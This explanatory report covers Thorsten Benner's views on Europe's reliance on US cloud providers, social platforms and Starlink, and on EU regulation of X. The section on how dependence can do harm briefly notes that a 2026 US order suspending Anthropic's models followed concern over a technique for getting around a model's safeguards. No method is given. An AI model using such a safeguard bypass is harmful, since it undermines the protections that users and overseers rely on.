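# Thorsten Benner on European dependence on US Big Tech and digital sovereignty

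## Who Thorsten Benner is and what Europe's dependence on US technology consists of

Thorsten Benner is co-founder and director of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, and writes on how Europe should handle its dependence on American technology firms. Europeans rent most of their computing power from three US companies, hold much of their political debate on US-owned social networks and, where cables do not reach, often go online through Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2015 Benner warned against most of the measures that politicians were promoting as "technological sovereignty". In January 2025 he called for firm regulation of Musk's platform X and heavy investment to replace Starlink. GPPi started a project on sovereignty in 2026.

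Benner came to technology from foreign policy. His profile on GPPi's website, *Thorsten Benner*, lists his fields as relations between the US, Europe and non-Western powers, policy towards China and the Asia-Pacific, peace and security, and data and technology politics. He studied political science, history and sociology at Siegen, York and Berkeley, and has a master's in public administration from Harvard. Before 2003 he worked for the German Council on Foreign Relations, the UN Development Programme and a policy project in Washington. Both books in his profile are about the United Nations.

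GPPi is a non-profit that does research and advises governments, international organisations and foundations. Benner runs it with two other directors, Philipp Rotmann and Julia Steets, and technology is one of its eight areas of work, so a GPPi publication does not necessarily reflect what he thinks. He gives his own view in his op-eds and interviews. He has written for *Die Zeit*, the *Financial Times*, *Foreign Affairs*, *Handelsblatt* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, among others. Op-eds are short, so they can make a demand and give a reason or two, but they rarely estimate the cost. Texts under his own name are also easier to find on platforms and satellites than on cloud computing and AI, so his position on the latter two is harder to determine.

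### What "digital sovereignty" means

Politicians use "digital sovereignty" and "technological sovereignty" more or less interchangeably. The core idea is that a state, or the EU, should be able to make its own choices about the technology it relies on. The term has no agreed definition beyond that, and Benner has criticised it as vague. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, found people claiming digital sovereignty on behalf of states, companies and individual citizens, in China and Russia as well as in Germany. They concluded that it functions more as political language than as a legal concept. Its popularity in Europe owes much to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance.

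The EU's official definition dates from June 2026. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines the term as Europe's ability "to develop, control and scale" critical technologies while "derisking and diversifying" its supply chains. De-risking means reducing the dependencies that another state could exploit, without ending trade with it. Developing technology and diversifying suppliers can compete for the same money. A government that buys chips from South Korea as well as the US, for example, diversifies its suppliers without developing any technology of its own. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, put the goal more plainly in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, saying that Europe wants "to make its own choices" and avoid dependence on single dominant suppliers.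 The EU's foreign-policy institute, EUISS, leans towards diversification. Its *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026) says that digital autonomy depends on Europe's ability to find partners abroad.

### The dependence, layer by layer

Policy people often describe digital technology as a "stack", in which AI runs on cloud computing and cloud computing runs on chips. *Get over your X*, a plan by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) for building European alternatives, goes through the stack layer by layer. The plan is advocacy, but its breakdown is useful because Europe's position differs a lot from one layer to the next.

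Europe's dependence is best measured in cloud computing, which means renting storage and processing power in someone else's data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70% of the European market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers had 15%, down from 29% in 2017, and the two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. The European share fell even though those providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, because the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. US providers invested about €10 billion in European facilities every quarter, which Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, called "an impossible hill to climb" for any challenger.

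Most newer figures seem to repeat this one. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law from June, uses "over 70%", and its companion paper cites Synergy. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) repeated the Commission's numbers in late November. The estimate also counts the United Kingdom, one of the two biggest cloud markets on the continent, as part of Europe, although the Commission presents the 15% as the share of EU providers.

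Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, also uses Synergy's data and gives the same three firms 67% of global spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. So the European market is hardly more concentrated than the world's. Europe's position differs from America's because all three leaders are foreign and no European rival has a comparable share.

There is no comparable market share figure for social platforms. According to ECFR, X and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, dominate, and Chinese-owned TikTok is the big exception to American ownership. User counts are a limited measure of dominance, since people use several networks at once, and a small network that politicians and journalists read can matter more than a large one. This dependence is also hard to end by spending money. A ministry can pay to move its files to another cloud provider, but it doesn't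 control which networks the public uses.

Starlink connects small dishes on the ground to satellites in low orbit. It had about 8,000 satellites in late 2025, according to ECFR. The EU's planned alternative, IRIS², is to have 290 and will not enter service before 2031, four years later than first planned. Most Europeans with a decent fixed line don't need Starlink, but it matters in war, in disasters and in remote places. Europe also relies on SpaceX to launch its own satellites. EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, chose SpaceX's Falcon 9 over the European Ariane 6 rocket. Europe's lower spending explains part of the gap. The EU and its member states invested less than €12 billion in space in 2023, compared with $66 billion in the US.

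Europe depends only partly on the US for chips. According to the European Commission in June 2026, the EU makes around 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies on East Asia as well as the US for the rest. The US is strong in chip design. Nvidia has a near-monopoly on AI chips, while European companies do about 1% of the world's chip design. Europe has one strong advantage in ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need. The EU aims to reach 20% of world production by 2030, but its auditors expect 11.3%.

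AI models are the newest layer, and there is no good market figure for them either. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the French company Mistral as the EU's only serious contender at the frontier. A business can switch models more easily than it can move its data out of a cloud, which helps if a single supplier raises its prices, but much less if a government has authority over several of the leading suppliers at once.

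Non-EU suppliers account for more than 80% of the digital goods, services, infrastructure and intellectual property that the EU uses, according to a much-quoted figure that the Commission takes from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. "Non-EU" includes Taiwan, South Korea, China and Britain, so the figure does not measure dependence on the United States.

### The Bonn index

All of these figures are snapshots, apart from the cloud series. A longer comparison appeared on 28 October 2026, in a study by the University of Bonn and the Vodafone Institute, the think tank of the telecoms company Vodafone. The study's Digital Dependence Index covers 51 countries, 16 of them European, according to the University of Bonn's *Europe’s Digital Dependence Is Rising* (2026). Its four parts cover patents, digital platforms, and trade in computing and telecoms equipment and in the related services.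 In an earlier edition, the University of Bonn team defined the underlying quantity as the share of a country's total demand for digital technology that foreign suppliers meet, from 0 (complete independence) to 1 (complete dependence).

Between 2010 and 2023 Europe's score rose by 0.5 percentage points, while China's fell by nearly 11 and that of the US by 6. "Rising" is a strong word for such a small change, and the more telling result is that China and the US became markedly less dependent while Europe did not. Within Europe, dependence rose by 13.7 points in Finland, 7.2 in Sweden and 3.1 in France, but fell by 5.5 in the Czech Republic and 4.2 in Poland. Europe was weakest in platforms, where its countries depended almost entirely on foreign providers. Besides social networks, platforms include the operating systems, search engines and cloud named in taz's *Europas digitale Abhängigkeit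 wächst* (2026).

The index has three limits as evidence of dependence on the US. It counts all foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. Its "Europe" includes Britain, Norway and Serbia, so the half-point is not a figure for the EU, although the university's announcement opens by treating it as one. And its data end in 2023, before Donald Trump returned to office and before most of the measures that Europeans now argue about. Maximilian Mayer, a professor at Bonn, blames the result on a lack of ambition and, above all, a lack of strategic priorities. Vodafone, which sells networks in Europe, has a commercial interest in how Europe sets those priorities.

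### How dependence can do harm

The worry about importing technology is who else can give orders to the supplier. Importing it is not harmful in itself, and small rich countries do it all the time.

First, a foreign government can demand data. The standard example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, short for Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (European Parliament, *European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, 2025). Under it, American authorities can require a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data that it controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt or Dublin. They need a warrant or another legal order, but storing data in Europe does not fully protect it if an American company holds it. The European Commission says such foreign laws may also conflict with European data protection rules.

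The US government can also have a service cut off. American sanctions left the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor without US digital services, as ECFR recounts, and American officials threatened to shut off Starlink in Ukraine during talks over the country's minerals.

The widest cut-off so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar every foreign national from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called the finding narrow and the order a misunderstanding. The Next Web reported that days before the order, Anthropic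 had been in talks to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

The order lasted until 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the Commerce Department lifted it after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on security, but kept the right to impose it again. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". The episode is weak evidence that Washington would coerce Europe, because the shutdown also hit American customers and wasn't aimed at Europe. But it clearly shows how fast a service can disappear, since Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day.

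American companies know that this frightens their customers. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud operations and to store backup data in Switzerland, according to *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. ECFR replies that an American company must in the end obey American law. CSIS argues that the US also depends on European technology and that a cut-off could drive European customers away for good. That is a fair argument against the fear of a total shutdown, because American firms would lose one of their largest markets. It carries less weight for narrower measures, such as cutting off one prosecutor, which would do the US very little harm.

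The other danger is that owners can use a service for their own political ends without any government telling them to. Musk, for example, has used X to take sides in European politics. The owner of a social network decides how it ranks posts, and outsiders have trouble proving that a change in the ranking favoured anyone. His leverage through Starlink is easier to see. Musk said Ukraine's "entire frontline" would collapse without it. When the Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, suggested Poland might look for another provider, Musk told him to be quiet and said there was no substitute.

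### What the DSA and the DMA allow

The EU has two main laws against misuse by owners, and the Commission enforces both against the largest companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as those to elections. The Commission can inspect offices and demand access to internal documents, data and algorithms. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

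The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law under which the Commission designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers may not, for example, rank their own products above those of rivals. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences, and for systematic breaches the Commission can order a company to sell parts of its business. In 2025 it fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under the DMA, far below the maximum.

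Neither law can exempt an American company from an order by the US authorities. By June 2026, the European Commission had not yet designated any provider as a gatekeeper for cloud services under the DMA, though it had been investigating two since November 2025. Enforcement also carries political risk. The Trump administration has tried to tie tariff relief to lower fines on American technology companies, according to CSIS, and Europe also relies on the US for its defence.

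## 2015: support for encryption and alliances, doubts about data localisation and state-built champions

Benner first wrote about technological sovereignty in response to the scandal over American spying. After newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations on 5 June 2013, politicians and companies in more than a dozen European countries proposed ways to protect data from foreign access. *Technological Sovereignty* (Maurer, Morgus and colleagues, 2014) catalogued these proposals and found that the German government was the most vocal. Its coalition agreement promised efforts to "regain technological sovereignty".

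Many of the proposals amounted to data localisation, a requirement that data be stored or routed within a given territory. France and Germany floated a "Schengen cloud", named after Europe's border-free travel area, to store Europeans' data inside that area. Deutsche Telekom and the French IT company Atos wanted "Schengen routing", which would keep internet traffic between European countries within those countries. In February 2014 the EU and Brazil agreed on an undersea cable that would bypass the US. A Finnish minister wanted a cable to Germany that would bypass Sweden, whose intelligence agency had given other agencies access to Baltic cables.

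### The study by GPPi and New America

Tim Maurer, Robert Morgus, Isabel Skierka and Mirko Hohmann wrote the study for GPPi and the Open Technology Institute of New America, a think tank in Washington. The EU partly funded it. Benner attended a workshop for the project in September 2014 but did not co-write the study. He adopted its main finding almost word for word in his own articles.

The authors asked whether each proposal would protect data against foreign surveillance and how else it would affect the internet. For the second question, they rated each proposal green, yellow or red on eight principles of internet policy, such as the free flow of information. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had agreed these principles in 2011. The ratings are the authors' judgements, and they expected some readers to disagree.

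Most of the technical proposals failed on the first question. Deutsche Telekom and another German provider had launched "E-Mail Made in Germany", which encrypted messages between servers. Many other providers had long used the same method, and it did not protect messages stored on a server. More than half of Germans polled still found the service helpful. New cables also failed, because a capable spy agency can tap them as easily as old ones.

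Local routing could even backfire. American rules are looser for spying abroad than for collecting data inside the US, so keeping data in Europe might make it legally easier for American agencies to collect. European agencies would also have easier access to the traffic and could share it with the Americans. The authors also worried that authoritarian governments could cite Germany's example when closing off their own networks.

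### Why "how" matters more than "where"

An email from Munich to Hamburg may pass through another country, because networks generally send data along the cheapest route. Schengen routing would keep it in Europe. But an intelligence agency that wants the message can still tap a European cable, put malware on the mail server or get a copy from an allied service. If the message is unencrypted, the agency can read it by any of these methods, wherever the server is.

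End-to-end encryption removes most of these openings. The sender's device scrambles the message, and only the recipient's device has the key to unscramble it, so anyone who copies it from a cable or a server can't read it. The agency then has to break into one of the two devices, and doing that person by person takes far more work than copying everything that runs through a cable. This makes mass surveillance much harder, though it doesn't stop an agency that is after one particular person. Encryption also doesn't necessarily hide metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when.

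In *Technological Sovereignty* (2015), published in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Benner concluded that encryption was "the only measure that directly contributes to greater data security". "Only" is too strong, since Maurer and colleagues also credit good security practice and qualified staff. But he was right to put encryption first if the aim was to stop spying, which was the aim most politicians gave in 2015.

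Encryption also keeps the police from reading messages. GPPi addressed this problem in 2016 commentaries that give the institute's position, not necessarily Benner's. *How Europe Can Get Encryption Right* rejected "backdoors", built-in ways for the authorities to read encrypted messages, because they would weaken security for everyone and criminals could switch to other tools. It argued that the police should instead get better at hacking individual suspects' devices. It also touched on dependence, noting that European investigators had less legal sway over American companies than their American colleagues did, and often no informal access to them. *The Encryption Debate We Need* asked the German government to appoint an expert commission on what the police would need.

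### Who holds the data

Within days of the study's release, the IT security expert Sandro Gaycken attacked it in the German business daily *Handelsblatt* as "propaganda from Silicon Valley". In *Beware the Siren Song from IT Nationalists*, Benner and Maurer (2014) replied that the EU had funded the study and that a German IT industry association also opposed the localisation plans. Managers from Hewlett-Packard's German arm and the American security firm Symantec did sit on the project's steering committee, but they held only two of its 15 seats, alongside officials, academics and a member of the European Parliament.

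According to Benner and Maurer, Gaycken also dismissed encryption because it was compatible with the business model of American technology companies. They called this narrow-minded. It is a weak objection to encryption's security value but a correct point about dependence. A company that encrypts its files and leaves them on Amazon's servers is safer from spies but just as dependent on Amazon.

Asking "how, not where" also leaves out which company holds the data and which government it must obey. The study came close to this point when it noted that a server's location affects the legal protection of data but does not determine who can access it. The US CLOUD Act later confirmed this, which weakens the case for data localisation but is also a reason to care about the provider's nationality. Encryption solves the problem only if the provider doesn't have the keys. The study's catalogue included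 a proposal for someone other than the cloud provider to hold them, but it had little political support. This approach also suits storage better than computing, because most software has to decrypt data to work with it.

The German government was already considering suppliers' nationality. In June 2014 it decided to move its contracts with the American company Verizon to Deutsche Telekom, and it was debating whether to exclude bidders that could not guarantee to keep its data from foreign authorities.

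### The dispute with Morozov

Evgeny Morozov, a writer known for criticising Silicon Valley, saw sovereignty as a question of American power. In a *Guardian* op-ed on 4 January 2015, he predicted that sovereignty would be the hottest digital theme for governments that year, as Guerreschi (2015) reported in *Technological Sovereignty needs new international cybersecurity standards*. Benner responded the next day in GPPi's *Blinded By Rage Against US Digital Hegemony* (2015) and reworked the piece for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* of 1 February.

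In the passages that Benner quotes, Morozov argues that Silicon Valley runs much of the world's communications infrastructure, that Washington exploits this, and that other countries are pushing back. Some people fear that their resistance will "balkanise" the internet into national pieces, but many governments see it as overdue "de-Americanisation". Morozov says China and Russia are responding to "the extremely aggressive tactics adopted by none other than the US". He adds that Washington probably carries out more surveillance than Moscow, Beijing and Tehran put together, which makes it hard to object to theirs.

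Benner agrees with Morozov that American dominance provokes counter-reactions, and that the US has lost its credibility as the guardian of a "free and open" internet. But he objects that Morozov lumps together very different policies, from local storage rules to bans on Gmail and Facebook. Benner wrote that no politician who used the term "technological sovereignty" had defined it precisely, which let them sell all sorts of measures under one label. Teevan, Pearson and Muscat (2026) could still make the same criticism of the EU in April 2026, two months before the Commission published its definition.

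He proposed sorting the measures by motive, and counted at least five:

- protecting government secrets
- protecting industry secrets
- protecting citizens' data from espionage and foreign surveillance
- supporting domestic digital companies against foreign competition
- giving the government more control over its own citizens' digital lives

The study discusses the first four. Benner's replies to Morozov add control over citizens, which he sets apart because it directs the state's power at its own people. When a democracy protects data from foreign spies, citizens and their elected representatives are sovereign over that data, whereas an authoritarian state that censors the internet is sovereign over its citizens.

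The distinction is sound when applied to governments' motives, but it is less clear when applied to the measures they adopt. A rule that keeps German email in Germany makes that email easier for German police to read, whatever the government intended. Maurer and colleagues also thought that ordinary citizens were more likely to be targeted by domestic agencies than by foreign ones.

Benner's harshest charge is that Morozov ends up justifying repression in China and Russia. The passages Benner quotes, which he selected as a critic, support this only in part. Morozov does call these countries' actions "proportional" to Washington's, and Benner had reason to object, since the word normally describes a justified response. But writing that China is reacting to the US explains its behaviour, which is not the same as excusing it. Morozov's remark about surveillance concerns America's credibility,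 on which Benner largely agrees with him. Benner also accuses him of treating fear of domestic unrest as a legitimate reason for control, but concedes that Morozov only "implies" this. The comparison with Western leftists who ended up legitimising communism goes well beyond anything in the quotations. In the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung version, Benner kept the comparison and the charge but cut a sentence suggesting that rage had blinded Morozov himself.

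Neither man, as Benner presents his argument, addresses the danger that a supplier or its government might withdraw a service, and the five motives don't include it either. Encryption does not help here, because it can't restore a company's access to its files. An article in the journal *Internationale Politik* later argued that European companies and administrations would probably "have to shut down" under a US embargo, according to *The battle for digital sovereignty*, a summary on a German foreign-policy news site. That is a guess, but Benner's 2015 remedies could not solve the problem it describes.

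### The "IT Airbus" and the democratic alliance

Protecting against a cut-off requires other suppliers. Some politicians already wanted the state to help create them, though mostly for other reasons. Alexander Dobrindt, Germany's minister for digital infrastructure, said digital sovereignty would cost "a lot of money" and recalled the big European aerospace programmes of the 1980s. Others spoke of an "IT Airbus", after the aircraft maker that European governments built up together to compete with American rivals.

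Benner expected "a white elephant that cannot fly". He argued in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that the digital industry moves too fast for a plan modelled on building the A380, Airbus's giant passenger jet. He was also suspicious of who would gain. Benner and Maurer wrote in their *Handelsblatt* reply that Deutsche Telekom was hoping for millions in contracts and subsidies, and that security experts were looking forward to consulting fees and research money.

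The Airbus comparison is still popular. Internationale Politik Quarterly has published an argument that a digital "Airbus moment" is long overdue, because a common European ambition made Airbus the world market leader. The Bundesbank (2026), Germany's central bank, used the same phrase in July. But it meant coordination and political support for private companies from almost every member state, which is closer to what Benner wanted than to a single state-built champion.

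His point about speed is convincing for apps and consumer software, where a product can be out of date before a government has chosen its contractors. It is less convincing for cloud computing, which Benner did not treat separately in 2015. Data centres take years and a great deal of money to build, and the main obstacle for European providers has been the scale of American investment.

Instead of an IT Airbus, he proposed investing in EU-wide cooperation between universities, start-ups, the military and civilian industry, so that Europe could catch up in "Industry 4.0", the German term for networked manufacturing. The proposal is one sentence long and does not specify an amount. So he did not oppose public funding for technology in principle, and he and Maurer had written that Germany and Europe "desperately need" a workable industrial policy for IT. His later call for large investment is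 more consistent with these positions than with his jokes about white elephants.

Benner argued that Europe should ally itself with democracies that shared its idea of internet freedom. He called Brazil the "natural partner" because it had just passed the Marco Civil da Internet, a law on internet rights that he considered very progressive. Together they should win over India and Indonesia, where the number of users was growing fastest. Brazil was an awkward example in one respect, because it had debated data localisation as part of that law and was the EU's partner in the undersea cable that was useless against spying, according to the GPPi and New America study.

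### 2018: a stronger case for regulation

By 2018 Benner's focus had moved from protecting data to regulating companies. In *How European Internet Foreign Policy Can Compete in a Fragmented World*, a study funded by the German foreign ministry, Hohmann and Benner (2018) argued that the old American doctrine of a free internet with minimal government no longer worked. Because the internet now organised everyday economic and political life, they wrote, democratic governments in Europe had realised that they had a duty to their citizens to regulate it more strongly, to guarantee rights and correct market failures.

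In *How Europe Can Promote a Free and Open Internet*, a short version for an American audience, Benner and Hohmann defended this against the charge of hypocrisy. A free and open internet "does not at all preclude responsible government intervention", they wrote, provided the rules protect individual rights and governments are subject to checks and balances. They were reusing the 2015 distinction between democratic and authoritarian sovereignty, now to defend European regulation.

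The two authors were also tougher on American companies. They accused Apple of posing as "high priests of privacy in the West" while giving in to China's demands, and wanted regulators to hold such companies to international human rights standards. India and Brazil still topped their list of partners. They warned that restrictions on data flows hurt smaller countries most, and wanted laws and technical systems to stay compatible across borders.

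Neither text treats dependence on American suppliers as a danger in itself. Benner and Hohmann did not call for European replacements, and even thought European diplomacy was more credible because nobody regarded Europe or its companies as dominant on the internet.

These two texts are the only signed ones by Benner on the subject found so far from between 2016 and November 2024, though he may well have written others. They show that regulation had become more important to him by mid-2018, but not when the change began. His view of American suppliers is unknown for more than six years of this period.

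## The winter of 2024–25: Musk, Trump's return and three measures against dependence

Benner returned to the subject in January 2025, after Elon Musk intervened in a German election campaign. Just before Christmas, Musk had written on X that "only the AfD can save Germany". The AfD (Alternative for Germany) is a far-right party that wants the country to leave the euro and the EU. About a week later, the daily *Die Welt* published an op-ed in which Musk explained his endorsement. On 9 January he streamed a conversation on X with the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel. It ranged from energy policy to Mars and included the claim that Hitler was a communist, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster.

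Musk was about to take a formal role in Donald Trump's new administration, and other technology leaders were courting Trump too. In December 2024 Meta and Amazon each promised $1 million for his inauguration. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the US. Zuckerberg, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai all attended the inauguration on 20 January.

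### Why Benner thought outrage was useless

In *Elon Musk and the helplessness of German liberal democratic elites*, an op-ed of 3 January, Benner (2025) agreed that German politicians had reason to worry. Musk had money, a platform and access to Trump, and Benner saw a danger that the American tech right would help far-right parties take power in key European countries. But he thought the politicians' indignation achieved nothing. He argued that hardly any German would vote for the AfD because Musk had endorsed it, and that complaints about Musk would not put AfD voters off.

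He was blunter in *I Recommend a Defiant Composure*, an interview Die Zeit published on 8 January 2025. Germany's vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, had asked citizens to sign a petition headed "Hands off our democracy, Mr. Musk!" Benner called this "completely inadequate" unless concrete proposals backed it up. He also advised politicians to ignore most of Musk's provocations.

Benner thought the greater threats to German democracy were internal. If Musk and Vladimir Putin stopped meddling that day, he told Die Zeit, the AfD would still appeal to far too many voters. In the op-ed he pointed to awkward coalitions that struggled to govern well. He also thought the "firewall", the other parties' agreement never to work with the AfD, only seemed to make the AfD more attractive as the sole alternative. Even over Musk's article, he worried less about Musk than about its German publisher, Axel Springer,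 which could give the AfD a breakthrough if its main outlets set out to normalise the party. He suspected, though, that Springer had printed the piece to help its business in America.

He was probably right about the votes. The AfD came second on 23 February with 20.8%, close to its January poll ratings. Musk's help is easier to see in the news coverage. *Elon Musk, the AfD and the Agenda Setting of the Radical Right*, a study from the Hamburg media institute Leibniz-HBI, counted 1,243 articles that mentioned Weidel in the week of the conversation, a record. On the day itself, 186 of the 205 articles about her also mentioned Musk. Coverage of the AfD as a whole rose less.

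If the AfD's strength has mainly domestic causes, hurting Musk's businesses will not weaken the party much. Benner's measures make more sense as a way to limit what Musk can do to Europe, and he did not always distinguish that aim from weakening the AfD.

Benner also treated Musk as a special case among technology owners. Rich Americans had always tried to influence politics, he told Die Zeit, but Musk was using his wealth to promote a "libertarian-authoritarian ideology" around the world. He accused Zuckerberg of "cheap pandering" to Trump and of wanting less regulation for his own benefit, but said Zuckerberg had not fully joined Musk's political project. Benner also thought Zuckerberg was right about the poor record of Meta's filters and fact-checks.

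The distinction fairly describes the two men in January 2025 but is a poor guide to dependence. Zuckerberg had just shown how quickly an owner can change course when a new government takes office. A country that relies on a company because its owner is moderate has no protection if he changes his mind or sells. Benner's three measures were all about Musk, and none dealt with Europe's dependence on American cloud providers.

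### Enforcing the law against X

Benner wanted the European Commission to make full use of the DSA against X and, urgently, against TikTok. He did not ask for a new law against X. A company that faces a large enough fine should find it cheaper to change its platform.

The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. It issued its first decision on 5 December 2025, eleven months after Benner's op-ed, and fined X €120 million. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) describes the three breaches the Commission found. X had misled users by selling its blue checkmark, which had once confirmed who an account belonged to. It had also restricted researchers' access to data and kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements. This was the first fine under the DSA. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed it in *EU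 stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) as proof that the law "can bite".

The €120 million fine can hardly have hurt Musk financially. *Contemplating 'Muskism' and the Age of Trillionaires* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that SpaceX's planned share sale in June 2026 might make him the world's first trillionaire, and the fine is roughly 0.014% of a trillion dollars. The changes to the platform may matter more. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed remedies for the breaches, according to *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026).

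But checkmarks have little to do with Benner's main worry, an owner who uses his platform to help a political party. To address that, the Commission would have to examine how X ranks posts. It has started to do this with TikTok, which it accused on 6 November 2026 of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that this was EU regulators' first direct challenge to a big platform's engagement-based recommendations. The finding is preliminary and concerns mental health, and it would be harder to prove that an owner had adjusted a feed to favour a party.

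American officials object that the DSA amounts to censorship. The fine on X is a weak example, because none of the three breaches concerns what people may post. X was fined partly for giving the impression that it had verified its users. The DSA doesn't require platforms to do so, as the Polish regulator UKE points out in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). The objection is stronger against the DSA's rules on wider risks, such as those to elections, because a platform that doesn't know how much the Commission expects of it may remove lawful posts as a precaution.

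Benner's reasoning makes the censorship charge harder to answer. He recommended regulating X as a way to "go after" Musk, in response to a political opinion Musk had published. If the Commission reasoned like that, it would be punishing speech, even if X had broken the law. It helps Benner's case that he also said Musk had to comply with existing rules and wanted the same treatment for TikTok. The Commission's record since then helps too. Its press release of 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which is unrelated to political opinion.

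The political conflict over enforcement was foreseeable. IIP's *EUROPE WITH TRUMP AS US PRESIDENT* (2025), an essay from a peace institute in Vienna, quoted the lawyer David Allen Green's warning in January 2025 that the EU would need to be willing to face "an ugly public multinational row". On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's case against the fine at the EU's General Court. According to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), a senior department official, Brett Shumate, accused the Commission of targeting American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", although X has millions of European users. A Commission spokesperson replied that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right" and that the case would not affect tariff talks.

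### Reducing dependence on Starlink and SpaceX

Benner called for "massive" investment to reduce Europe's dependence on Starlink and SpaceX's rockets. He did not say Europe had to stop using them entirely, and it may not need to. Musk's threats matter much less to a government that can switch its army and emergency services to another network, even a slower and more expensive one.

In December 2024, weeks before the op-ed, the EU signed the contract for IRIS², its own satellite network, at an estimated cost of €10.6 billion. Benner didn't mention it in either text, so it is unclear whether he wanted more money for IRIS² or something else. IRIS² is still years from entering service. The French company Eutelsat already has more than 600 satellites in low orbit through its OneWeb network, but they offer far less capacity than Starlink.

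The Italian government was still negotiating with Musk's SpaceX that same January, according to a France 24 programme note in Podcast Addict's *Musk, a pro-populist thorn in the EU's side* (2025).

The best argument against Benner's proposal is that Europe could spend heavily and still get a network that is too small and too late. Hendrix reported that SpaceX planned to offer about 556 million shares at $135 each, or $75 billion, several times what the EU and its member states invested in space in 2023. SpaceX also keeps its costs down by launching its satellites on its own reusable rockets. A European operator without a comparable rocket would have to pay more or hire SpaceX. Europe therefore has little chance of matching Starlink for ordinary customers. A smaller network for governments is more realistic, and it would cover the uses where a cut-off would do the most damage.

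The proposal was striking because Benner had predicted in 2015 that a state-backed "IT Airbus" would be a white elephant. He did not explain the change in either text. Satellites differ from the software and internet services he had in mind then. They take years to build and stay in orbit for years, so a slow public programme is at less of a disadvantage than it would be in consumer apps. Governments are also major customers for secure communications and can keep a supplier in business with their orders. And Europe has built satellites and rockets for decades, partly through Airbus itself.

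His reason for spending was also different. In 2015 he was arguing with people who wanted to stop American spying or help German industry, and a new industrial champion was a poor way to stop spying. A second satellite network directly addresses the danger that the owner of the only one will switch it off.

The two positions are therefore consistent in principle. But his old doubts about speed and about who gets the money also apply to satellites. SpaceX put thousands of them into orbit in about six years, while IRIS² is already behind schedule. Benner did not name a sum or a supplier, or say how to stop established companies from collecting subsidies for a late product, as he had accused Deutsche Telekom of hoping to do.

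### Boycotting Tesla

Benner's third proposal, in the op-ed, was to "organize a consumer boycott against Tesla". He put it more gently to Die Zeit, saying "we could motivate" citizens who didn't want to support Musk to stop buying the cars. Asked whether he meant a boycott, he said it would be smarter than signing a petition. GPPi lists a podcast from 17 January under the title "Behandelt Tesla so wie die Marke Thor Steinar" ("Treat Tesla like the brand Thor Steinar"), a reference to a clothing label popular with German neo-Nazis. The comparison suggests that a boycott could also work by making the car embarrassing to own.

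Much of Musk's wealth was in Tesla shares, so weak sales could lower the share price and leave him with less to spend on politics. In *Protesting Tesla Can Hurt Elon Musk*, a February 2025 podcast from The Nation, the Tesla critic Ed Niedermeyer argued that problems with Tesla's business model made Musk vulnerable to protests against the company.

But a boycott does nothing about dependence. Europeans can boycott Tesla because they can buy an electric car from many other companies. A boycott may also hurt the wrong people, since one of Tesla's biggest European investments is a factory in Grünheide, near Berlin, whose workers have no say in Musk's politics.

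Tesla's European sales fell by roughly a quarter in 2025, and much more steeply in Germany. The German figure fits a political explanation, but Tesla also had an ageing range of cars and growing competition from Chinese makers, so nobody can say how much a boycott contributed. Musk remained rich whatever its effect. Consumers can do little to boycott SpaceX, whose expected value of $1.77 trillion in June 2026 made his fortune less dependent on car buyers than it had been in January 2025.

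### Trump and Musk

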